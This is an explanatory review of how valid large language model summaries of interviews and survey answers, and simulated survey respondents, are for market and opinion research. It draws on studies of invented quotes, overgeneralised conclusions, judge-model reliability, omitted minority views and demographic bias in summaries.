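# Validity of language model summaries and simulated respondents in market and survey research

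## What are AI summaries and simulated respondents, and what would make them valid?

Market researchers and pollsters use large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, in two ways. The first is to summarise what people said in interviews or wrote in their own words on questionnaires. The second is to simulate respondents, with no real people answering. The researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a middle income, and instructs it to answer survey questions as she would.

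The description is called a persona, and the result is a simulated respondent, which vendors also call a "synthetic respondent". A set of simulated respondents meant to represent a population is a simulated sample, or "silicon sample". A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, though some vendors use the term for any simulated respondent.

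A reader who has the transcripts can find errors in a summary of what people said. A simulated answer is a prediction, and researchers can check it only by asking real people the same question or waiting to see what they do. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call simulating answers the riskiest of the core tasks they consider. They cover summarising under two headings. They judge writing up finished results a manageable risk but sorting and interpreting open-ended answers a high one, and they note that researchers adopted tools for sorting and interpreting with comparatively little scrutiny. Some organisations accept AI for summarising but not for simulating respondents. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, uses AI to help sort open-ended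 answers into categories but takes the answers themselves only from people.

### How a survey draws conclusions from a sample

A survey of 1,000 people can describe more than 250 million US adults if the pollster uses a probability sample. In such a sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and a random draw decides who gets an invitation. Statisticians can then calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. If half the population approves of a president, about 95 of every 100 such samples will show approval between 47 and 53 percent. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, explains in Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling that Pew draws addresses at random from a list of all US homes and contacts them by mail, so people can't volunteer.

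People volunteer for opt-in panels, often in response to an advertisement that offers a reward, and no one knows what chance a given person had of joining. Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting. If young men make up 15 percent of the population and 10 percent of the sample, each young man's answer counts one and a half times. Weighting assumes that, among people who share characteristics such as age, sex and education, those who joined would on average answer like those who did not. Eckman (2025) writes this assumption as E(Y | X, R) = E(Y | X), where Y is the answer, X is the characteristics used for weighting and R is whether the person joined. Kennedy says that opt-in polls can come close to probability polls on questions such as presidential approval, but that they have produced erroneous data on young adults and on rare things such as belief in conspiracy theories.

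Probability samples depend on a similar assumption, because most people who are invited do not take part. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a response rate of 86 percent among the panel members it approached for a June 2026 survey, but 3 percent when it also counts everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it.

A simulated sample contains nobody drawn from the population, which is why the AAPOR task force of Rothschild and colleagues prefers the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples". It also means that the usual margin of error does not describe the sample's accuracy. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. In a random sample of people, a tenfold increase would cut the sampling error by about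 two thirds.

### Why there is demand, and who is trying the methods

Surveys take time and money. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them.

Opt-in panels are cheaper but attract fraud. In an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults reported in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Across four trap questions of this kind, 18 percent gave at least one answer that was almost certainly false. AI makes such fraud easier to scale. In Kennedy's hypothetical example, five automated accounts that each complete 200 one-dollar surveys a day would earn their owner $30,000 a month. Fraud is a reason to look for alternatives,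 but it also makes those alternatives harder to test, because a simulation scored against an opt-in panel is being compared with data that contain errors.

Simulating respondents may save less money than it seems to. Morris and colleagues put the cost of about 15,000 interviews on their company Verasight's panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or less than five dollars each. Simulation would save the most on people who are expensive to reach, but the AAPOR task force suspects that models imitate these people worst.

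Interest has grown quickly all the same. In October 2024, Rothschild, Brand and colleagues described the market's adoption of simulated answers as limited (*Opportunities and risks of LLMs in survey research*, 2024). They counted one paper on the subject at that year's AAPOR conference, against six on using models to code open-ended answers. By March 2026, the news site Axios was citing a figure on Americans' trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates respondents. The article did not at first say that the survey was simulated (New Statesman, 2026). The survey-software company Qualtrics now offers synthetic data too, according to 50+1 (2026), a poll aggregator that declines to collect simulated results.

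Gallup is testing simulated respondents with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability-based panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Simulated respondents built from these interviews and from ordinary survey answers are then asked new questions, and Gallup compares their answers with those of its human panel. Marlar and Ritter say the early results for the general population were close enough to justify continuing, particularly on questions near the interview topics, and they promise details later. They also plan to measure how accuracy falls as questions move away from those topics and as the interviews age. Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates or to replace people in its tracking research. It is considering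 uses such as testing questionnaires and new concepts before a full study.

### What a valid summary needs

A method is valid to the extent that its results support the conclusions people draw from them. A summary's validity depends on its faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness is whether the source material supports each statement in the summary. Coverage is the share of the views in the source material that the summary includes.

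Suppose a bank interviews 40 customers: 28 complain about fees, nine find the app confusing, and three are blind and cannot log in with a screen reader. The summary "Customers are unhappy about fees" is faithful but covers only one of the three complaints. Adding "and many plan to leave", when nobody mentioned leaving, would make it less faithful without improving its coverage. A longer summary can include all three complaints, but it has more sentences that might be wrong.

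Coverage is the harder of the two to measure because someone first has to list the views in the source. A coder who splits the complaints about the app into five kinds will get a different score from one who keeps them together. Neither property fully captures emphasis. A summary that says "Some customers mentioned fees" is supported by the interviews but misleading when 28 out of 40 customers mentioned them.

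Rothschild, Brand and colleagues had GPT-4 extract four main points from news articles. Hundreds of participants judged these points about as faithful and factual as standard summary points. This result is encouraging, but news articles are edited and probably easier to summarize than 40 customers who contradict one another. The ratings also don't measure what the model left out.

### Five levels at which to test a simulated sample

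The topline is the result of a question for the whole population, before any breakdown by group. Most people look at this result, but it can be accurate even when the group results are wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, if two parties are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other favour a law, the topline is 50 percent. A simulation in which half of each party favours the law matches the topline exactly but misses both parties by 30 points.

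Real tests of subgroups show a milder version of this. Across 16 political questions, Morris and colleagues found an average error of 6.6 points overall, 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats. The estimates for both parties were skewed towards an even split.

Simulated respondents can give correct results for every subgroup and still get the relations between answers wrong. Suppose half of a company's customers care about recycled packaging and half would pay a higher price. If these are the same people, 50 percent of customers are a market for an expensive recycled product. If the two attitudes are unrelated, 25 percent are. Charts of each question separately would look the same in both cases. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) tests these relations by comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of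 US adults, on 52 questions about attitudes.

An individual-level test compares each simulated respondent with the particular person it imitates. Here too, errors can offset one another in the total. In Verasight's first experiment, the simulated approval rating of Donald Trump was only about four points off, even though the model predicted approval for roughly 20 percent of the people who actually disapproved. Such errors may not matter to a pollster who wants only the national figure, but they should matter to a company that sells digital twins of named customers. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitated.

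The last comparison is with later behaviour, such as votes or purchases. Human surveys can fail this test too, since people say they will buy things and then do not. A simulation that reproduced a survey perfectly would reproduce that error. In principle, a model might also forecast sales well without resembling any survey.

At each of these levels, it matters whether the answer could have been in the model's training text, which includes many published polls and election results. An out-of-sample test avoids this problem by using results that did not exist or were unavailable to the model during training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested simulated forecasts that the researchers had finalized for 14 races five weeks before the vote.

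### How to measure the error

Different measures can give opposite verdicts on the same data. Suppose that people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and that a simulation answers it too:

| Answer | Humans | Simulation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The mean is 3 in both columns, so a researcher who compares only means will find no error. But the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, differs. It is 0.2 × (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 2 for the humans and 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 for the simulation, a tenth as much. Simulated answers tend to vary less than human answers, which researchers call variance collapse. A firm looking for enthusiasts would conclude from the simulation that there are none, although 20 percent of the humans answered 5.

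Mean absolute error is the average gap between the human and simulated shares across the answer options. In the example it is (20 + 10 + 60 + 10 + 20) / 5 = 24 points. Some studies instead report the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap and gives large gaps more weight. In the example it is about 30 points.

Mean absolute errors are not directly comparable between questions with different numbers of answer options. The maximum is 100 points with two options but 40 with five, so the same error is a larger discrepancy with five. Zero is not a realistic target, because even a second human poll would not match the first exactly. Morris and colleagues therefore drew 100 random sets of 1,000 respondents from their human data and calculated how far each set's results were from the full results. They call the average deviation the "sampling floor". For a yes-or-no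 question that splits people evenly, it would be a little over one point.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not measure whether the differences within each set are the same size. If support for a policy is 30, 50 and 70 percent among young, middle-aged and old people, and a simulation gives 48, 50 and 52, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the simulation has shrunk a 40-point generation gap to four. Verasight found a less extreme version of this in its Senate test, where the simulated differences between demographic groups correlated at 0.79 with those in a large voter poll but were too small.

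Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers match their earlier ones when they are asked the same questions again. Researchers treat it as a ceiling, because they don't expect a model to predict people's answers better than people repeat them, and report the simulation's score as a percentage of it. A study of Colgate's consumer surveys is the source of one often-quoted score, 90 percent of this ceiling.

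A simulation's score as a percentage of human reliability is its agreement with people's answers divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers and a simulation matches 72 percent of them, it scores 90 percent but gets 28 percent of the answers wrong. The calculation also works with correlations. If a simulation correlates at 0.54 with human answers and the retest correlation is 0.60, it also scores 90 percent, but it accounts for only 29 percent of the variation (0.54 squared). A simulation could in theory score above 100 percent, because a person's second answer contains new random variation, and a model that captured only the stable part of opinion would have none. In standard measurement theory, such a model's correlation with human answers could reach the square root of the retest correlation, about 0.77 in this case.

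### Who produces the evidence

Many of the organisations that test simulations would gain from a particular result. Verasight surveys people for clients, so it would gain if simulations did badly. It has published several critical reports, beginning with *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025). Prolific, which supplies paid participants to researchers, has the same interest. So does NORC, which offers clients its own human panel, AmeriSpeak, and argues for human data in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. PyMC Labs, a consultancy, Simile and Aaru all build simulations and benefit when they do well. Gallup has interests on both sides because it runs a human panel and is evaluating a partner's method. Jenny Marlar, who co-wrote Gallup's announcement, also co-chaired the AAPOR task force.

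Pew has less money at stake, since its main funder is a charity, The Pew Charitable Trusts, but it is not entirely neutral. It runs a large human panel, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents Pew's own experiment and states Pew's belief that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Most university researchers sell neither panels nor simulations, but academic and commercial work overlap, as Simile's origins at Stanford show.

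Commercial products are also hard to evaluate independently. According to *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, by the research consultancy Naxion, vendors rarely offer their simulated respondents for testing, so most independent evaluators build their own with a general-purpose model. Naxion considers many of these tests "almost preordained to produce evidence of inadequacy", but does not conclude that the commercial systems are much better. A poor result for a home-made simulation is therefore weak evidence against a vendor's product. The vendor's own figures are also limited evidence until outsiders can run the same test.

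## Do AI summaries of interviews and open answers report what people said?

Researchers who summarise interviews with a language model usually work in stages. They give the model transcripts or open-ended answers, and it picks out quotes or attaches short labels called codes, such as "fees too high". It then merges codes that mean the same thing, groups them into themes and writes a synthesis. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, an interview study, researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro code each response, merge the codes into 16 and propose themes several times. The researchers then chose among the proposed themes. They reviewed the output of every stage.

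Consult, a tool the UK government built for public consultations, also assigns themes to each response after listing them, according to *Consult*, the official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This makes it possible to count how many responses raise each theme.

### Invented quotes and misattributed words

In September 2024, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot five health datasets that human researchers had already analysed and published (*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, 2025). They used a single prompt to request codes, themes, supporting quotes and the number of participants behind each theme, all within 800 words. On average, 58 percent of Copilot's quotes did not exist in the data. Most of its material came from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than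 150, and it never gave the number of participants per theme. In the human researchers' papers, 15 percent of the quotes were untraceable, but some of these may be genuine because one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the design of this test. He reanalysed one of the five datasets, on parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who support them. From this dataset, Copilot had produced eight quotes, seven invented and one altered, and no themes about the practitioners. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time, then merged the codes and formed themes in separate prompts. He obtained themes for both groups and 273 quotes, including 20 that he could match to the original researchers' paper. He changed the model as well as the workflow, so the comparison does not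 isolate the workflow's effect. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before the Copilot test, so the difference is not obviously due to a newer model.

Invented quotes were rare in a later test. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT (a set of prompts that adapts ChatGPT to this kind of work) to code a two-hour focus group with seven people who had long-term health conditions. They checked by hand all 168 passages that the models cited as evidence for their codes, and only two failed outright. In 14 cases, however, the models had coded the facilitators' words, although the transcript labelled them clearly and the rules excluded them.

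In this way, a summary can include a theme that no respondent raised and attach a real quote to it. In a focus group about a new product, the summary could attribute the moderator's description of its benefits to customers. The prompt can also cause such errors. In *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, researchers noticed that invented content was infrequent but often copied the sentence patterns of the examples in their prompt. They rated most of the model's summaries good and about a fifth poor.

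If the model has to quote word for word, researchers can catch invented quotes by searching the transcript for them. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, the first prompt allowed paraphrases. These made the quotes hard to verify, so the researchers changed the prompt to require exact wording.

### Real quotes, overgeneralised

A quote can be genuine without supporting the sentence above it. Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) found this in a study of diabetes care at 12 US community health centres, reported in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*. Their teams had conducted 167 interviews with clinicians, administrators, patient representatives and others, totalling about 1.3 million words. They had nine months to use the interviews to revise a programme for improving care.

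They introduced the model in four steps. They first did a small part of the work by hand to learn what it involved. Then they divided the task into parts and decided which ones needed a person. They compared results with and without the model on a small sample before applying the method to everything.

The researchers used GPT-4o to describe each health centre's practices on 19 topics, such as team-based care. When they gave it a whole interview and the definition of a topic, its answers were vague and missed relevant material, so they split the topics into 177 narrower questions. For each question, software searched the transcripts for passages with a related meaning and passed only those to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model returned three to five points, each with a one-sentence summary and a quote, and a script confirmed that the quotes appeared in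 the transcripts. Requiring a quote for every statement reduced the number of invented claims.

The researchers also found two biases in the model's answers. When a question included examples of what the researchers expected, the answers followed those examples too closely, so the researchers asked the question again without them. The answers also focused on what the centres did well and underreported their difficulties, so the researchers paired each question with one about barriers.

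They then compared the method with manual coding of six interviews on four topics. The model and the human researcher often chose the same quotes, but the model's summaries often generalised from a few excerpts to the whole health centre. For example, a summary might turn one nurse's remark that she has no time to talk to patients into "Staff have no time to talk to patients." The researcher had read every transcript from the centre and could tell whether others shared a view, while the model had only the retrieved passages. When a topic had barely come up at a centre, the search returned loosely related passages and the model presented them as relevant, whereas the researcher noted that there was nothing to report and explained why.

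Ronaghi and colleagues used the model's summary sentences mainly to find quotes, and often went back to the transcripts before drawing conclusions. They still think they could not have covered all the topics and centres by their deadline without the model. One researcher had needed 20 hours to code three interviews on four topics by hand. They estimate that manual coding at that pace would take 310 hours per centre and 93 working weeks for all 12.

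This is an estimate of the work avoided, based on one person's speed. The net saving is smaller, because the team also had to write the 177 questions, build the software and reread transcripts, and they did not report the total time this took. They directly timed another task, combining short summaries from the 12 centres into a comparison. Using the model's output as a reference cut the time by 30 percent for one researcher and 55 percent for another, but each wrote only two comparisons, one with the model and one without.

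### Lost qualifications

A summary can also broaden a claim by dropping a number or changing a tense. Suppose eight of 12 interviewees found an app slow. "Users find the app slow" drops the number and switches to the present tense, which turns a finding about 12 people into a claim about users in general. "The company should speed up the app" adds a recommendation that the interviewees may not have made.

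*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured such changes in summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a general statement without a quantity, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its source.

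DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so in at most 20 percent. Broad conclusions were more common when the prompt told the models to avoid inaccuracies than when it simply asked for a summary. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

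Human experts had summarised the same 100 articles for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds rise faster than percentages. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 76 percent of the models' would have.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* suggests that models learn to exaggerate from the texts they are trained on. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer those that sound widely applicable.

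These rates don't apply directly to interviews. A scientific abstract is short and carefully qualified, while people in interviews ramble and contradict themselves. The test is also strict, since a change to the present tense is enough to count as a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the test in print with models from late 2026. Ronaghi and colleagues found the same problem in interviews, using models of a similar age.

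### Counts of quotes and counts of people

*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow that extracts quotes, assigns each to a theme and ranks the themes by number of quotes. The test data were about 5.5 million Reddit entries and 1,058 interviews in which a chatbot asked US adults about the economic effects of AI.

The researchers checked for errors at two points. In each round of tuning the extraction prompt on Reddit, one researcher reviewed the results from 1,000 discussions and checked that the quotes matched the original sentences. Tuning continued until the researcher and the model agreed on relevance more than 70 percent of the time. At the end, two researchers read every theme in every report and traced three randomly chosen quotes per theme back to the data.

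These checks are good at finding invented quotes but weaker at judging relevance, because a 70 percent threshold lets through many quotes that a person would reject. A later step labelled 27 percent of the 122,191 Reddit quotes off-topic. Three quotes per theme are also too few to show whether the model sorted thousands of others correctly.

The ranking is also limited because the workflow counted each message as a quote. After filtering, the interviews supplied 16,029 messages, or about 15 per person. One person who repeats a complaint can therefore add more to a theme's count than several people who mention it once. To report how many people hold a view, a researcher has to count each person once per theme.

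Liu and colleagues compared the results with 22 themes that two researchers had drawn by hand from six reports by Gallup, Pew and others. The workflow found 16 of them on Reddit, 16 in the interviews and 18 across both sources, along with 13 themes that were not in the reports. These counts measure coverage, but a theme can match a heading in a Gallup report and still misdescribe what the interviewees said. The chatbot had not asked about some of the missing themes, such as mental health at work. Liu and colleagues did not test the accuracy of the underlying method, which they regard as established by earlier research.

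In a separate trial, 11 policy researchers used an early version of the tool for 10 to 15 minutes. They found two more themes on average than with their usual methods, and all thought it would fit into the early stages of their work. They rated the quality of the data lowest.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to split a summary into single claims, check each one against the source and report the share that the source supports:

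faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Take the bank from the previous section, where 28 of 40 customers complained about fees and nine found the app confusing. Suppose a summary says: "Most customers complained about fees, and many plan to leave. Some find the app confusing because it has too many menus." It makes four claims:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Most customers complained about fees | Yes |
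| Many plan to leave | No, nobody mentioned leaving |
| Some find the app confusing | Yes |
| The cause is too many menus | No, nobody mentioned menus |

The score is 2 / 4, or 50 percent. If the checker had scored whole sentences, the score would have been zero, because each sentence contains an unsupported claim. Scores are therefore comparable only when the checkers split text in the same way. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026), for example, defines a statement as a complete assertion about a theme or its frequency, and counts each pairing of a theme with a number as one statement.

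The evidence a claim needs depends on its scope. One quote is enough to support "A customer complained about fees", but confirming that most customers did requires going through all 40 interviews and counting. A script that only looks for the quotes would pass both claims.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a low rate to a client who would care about a higher one. Hill and colleagues calculated three rates from the same 168 passages, averaging over the three models. The rate was 1.2 percent when they counted only evidence that failed outright, 8.6 percent when they added the facilitators' words, and 12.4 percent when they also included passages that matched only partly.

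### Can a second model do the checking?

Checking every claim by hand takes much of the time that the model saved, so researchers may want another model to do it. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*. They had five models state in one sentence what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 3,560 sentences. Trained human raters scored 60 of them, with three raters per sentence.

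The human raters and the judge ranked the five models as follows:

| Model | Rank by human raters | Rank by judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 |
| Command R+ | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.60, but with only five models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Both rankings put the same two models at the bottom, and Han and colleagues conclude that a judge is useful for eliminating weak models. Even that conclusion is based on a small sample, and many of Gemini's sentences broke off in the middle.

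The judge's scores for single sentences were less useful. It gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top mark for coherence. Its marks for faithfulness varied more, and where they differed most from the human raters' marks, they were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. When a speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the speaker was astonished. The raters gave this 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 because the speaker had not stated it. When another speaker said "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The raters gave this 2.22, but the judge gave it 5.

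The second mistake is more serious for a researcher because the judge approved a claim with almost no support. Han and colleagues chose these cases because the disagreement was large, so the cases don't show how often such mistakes happen. The judge was a 2024 model with general-purpose scoring instructions, and it rated interpretations, which is harder than checking a factual claim. A newer model that compares single claims with the transcript might do better, but a team should test it on claims that people have already checked before relying on it.

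Human raters are also an imperfect standard. In this study, a single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. When Han and colleagues averaged the scores of three raters, reliability rose to between 0.74 and 0.78.

### Scale, consistency and human disagreement

The strongest evidence for these tools comes from sorting large numbers of written answers. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that the AI tool Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. Consult agreed with human analysts 83 percent of the time, while two human teams doing the same task agreed with each other 55 percent of the time.

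In a UK government evaluation of Consult, an AI tool that labels responses by theme, 125 people reviewed its labels for 87,738 responses to questions about disability benefits. The reviewers left the themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses. When two reviewers handled the same response, they chose identical themes 65 percent of the time. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) found that Consult ranked the themes in a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures in almost the same order as expert reviewers did.

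On this evidence, Consult agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. However, the government was evaluating its own tool, and reviewers who see a suggested theme may accept it rather than choose one independently. To address this, the Department for Transport tested its own consultation tool against analyses by people who had not seen its output, and in a live consultation where reviewers could correct it. Highways Magazine reports raw agreement with experts of over 92 percent and an estimated saving of 50 to 70 percent of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. The department runs about 55 consultations a year.

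Raw agreement can look high because most themes do not apply to most answers. In the focus group that Hill and colleagues studied, a given code applied to 7.8 percent of passages on average, so an analyst who never assigned a code would have agreed with the expert panel about 92 percent of the time. The models agreed with the panel 93.5 percent of the time and two human analysts 92.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.34 for both the models and the human analysts.

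The averages were equal, but the results differed by topic. On passages about how people and AI interact in healthcare, the models' kappa was 0.50 and the human analysts' was 0.11. On passages about involving patients in the design of the service, it was 0.02 for the models and 0.15 for the analysts. Hill and colleagues also had the models and the analysts develop their own themes without a list of codes. Only ChatGPT-5 met their standard for being no worse than the human analysts. When participants talked about support from other patients, the models recorded their explicit remarks, while the human analysts identified more of what they only implied.

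## Do AI summaries leave out minority views?

A summary can contain only true statements and still leave out what some participants said. If the summary of the bank interviews described earlier mentions only the fees and the confusing app, the bank will not learn that three blind customers cannot log in.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) reports an audit of a real summary made up of statements selected from a larger collection about local issues. About 21 percent of the statements in the collection concerned infrastructure and transit, but the summary included none of them. Urban planning and the environment made up 16 percent of the collection and half of the summary.

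Checking a summary claim by claim cannot reveal omitted views because it covers only what the summary includes. To find omissions, a checker has to go through the people who spoke and look for each person's views in the summary.

### Rare opinions and demographic minorities

A minority opinion is one that few people hold, whoever they are. Members of a demographic minority may hold common opinions or rare ones. For example, a blind customer who complains about a bank's fees shares the most common complaint, while a sighted customer may be the only one who wants the bank to bring back paper statements.

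To find out whether a summary drops rare opinions, researchers have to count how many people raised each one. To check whether it neglects a demographic group, they also need to know who said what, because a summary can include every opinion and still take all its detail from one group.

### Do summaries represent people who feel outnumbered?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of minority opinions here. The researchers collected 300 written answers from people in the US to each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, health care and tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of the answers. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, read a summary and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. Because the raters had not written the summarised answers,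 a low rating could mean either that the summary left out their view or that nobody in the sample had expressed it.

The researchers used the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how well a person with a given opinion would feel represented by a given summary. For a case study on minority opinions, they asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact and how AI had changed the participant's life, and collected 1,000 new answers to each question. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes as the minority. The models summarised all 1,000 answers to each question together. The researchers prompted them for an overall summary and did not mention rare views.

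Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the open-ended question about AI.

DeliberationJudge's scores run from 0 to 1, but they are converted from a scale of −1 to 7, which is wide enough to also hold comparisons between summaries. The 0.08 gap on tariffs is therefore 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 points on the 1-to-5 scale that people used, and the 0.02 gap on AI is 0.16 points. If everyone else gave an average rating of 3.5, the minority's average would be about 2.9 on tariffs and 3.3 on AI. The 0.08 gap does not mean that the summaries left out 8 percent of minority views. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models tested in the main study differed by 0.07 on the average of all four qualities that people rated.

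The scores in the case study are not very precise predictions. DeliberationJudge's predictions of how well people felt represented had a correlation of 0.47 with their real ratings, and only 0.20 on two topics outside its training. Random errors largely cancel out over 1,000 answers, but if DeliberationJudge tends to score unusual opinions too low, part of the gap comes from that bias.

People can also misjudge how common their opinion is, so the researchers tried a second definition of a minority view. They used software to pick out answers that differed in meaning from others on the same side or topic. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs, 0.04 on AI, and about 0.036 across all ten original questions. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of about 0.001.

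The two definitions picked out different people, with less than 10 percent overlap. One participant who felt outnumbered was unsure what tariffs would do, as many others were. The software flagged another who welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race, but who did not feel part of a minority. Neither definition measures how many people hold a position, but the gap appears under both, which is some reassurance.

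### Do summaries treat demographic groups differently?

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, worked with 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Three models summarised each interview five times and listed the person's core values, which the researchers treated as themes. The models then repeated the task with one sentence added to the prompt, stating the person's race and gender. For each theme and group, the researchers calculated:

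theme shift = share of interviews with the theme when the prompt states race and gender − share without that sentence

If "hard work" appeared for 20 of 40 white men without the sentence and for 24 with it, the shift would be 10 percentage points. The interviews are identical in both conditions, so a consistent shift must come from the model.

All three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men when the prompt stated their race and gender. Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and Llama 3.2 3B listed perseverance less often for Black women. Twenty themes, four groups and three models make 240 comparisons, and about a dozen would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. The result for Black men is the most credible because it recurs across models. Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the differences as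 small and say some of the models may still be good enough to use.

Three psychology researchers who knew the interviews also rated the ordinary summaries, written without the added sentence, for eight people. Their average ratings for accuracy, from 1 to 4, were:

| Model | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
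| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

All three models summarized men's stories less accurately than women's, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Accuracy also differed by race in two models, but in opposite directions, and the third showed no racial difference. Each average covers only four interviewees, however. The raters found racial stereotypes in 8 to 21 percent of summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. They also noticed that the models left out painful events. For example, summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death.

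The study covered one set of interviews. It used three small open models because privacy rules kept the data off commercial services. The models interpreted one person's life at a time, so the results don't show how often a summary of many people's answers would leave out a group's views. They also don't show how a large current model would do.

What a summary omits can depend more on the model used than on any tendency models share. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of 617 care records from London and had models summarise both. Google's Gemma used terms for physical health about 5 percent more often for men and terms for mental health 8 percent more often. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications. Llama 3 showed no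 significant differences. The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so Rickman attributes the gap in Gemma's summaries mainly to details left out of the women's summaries.

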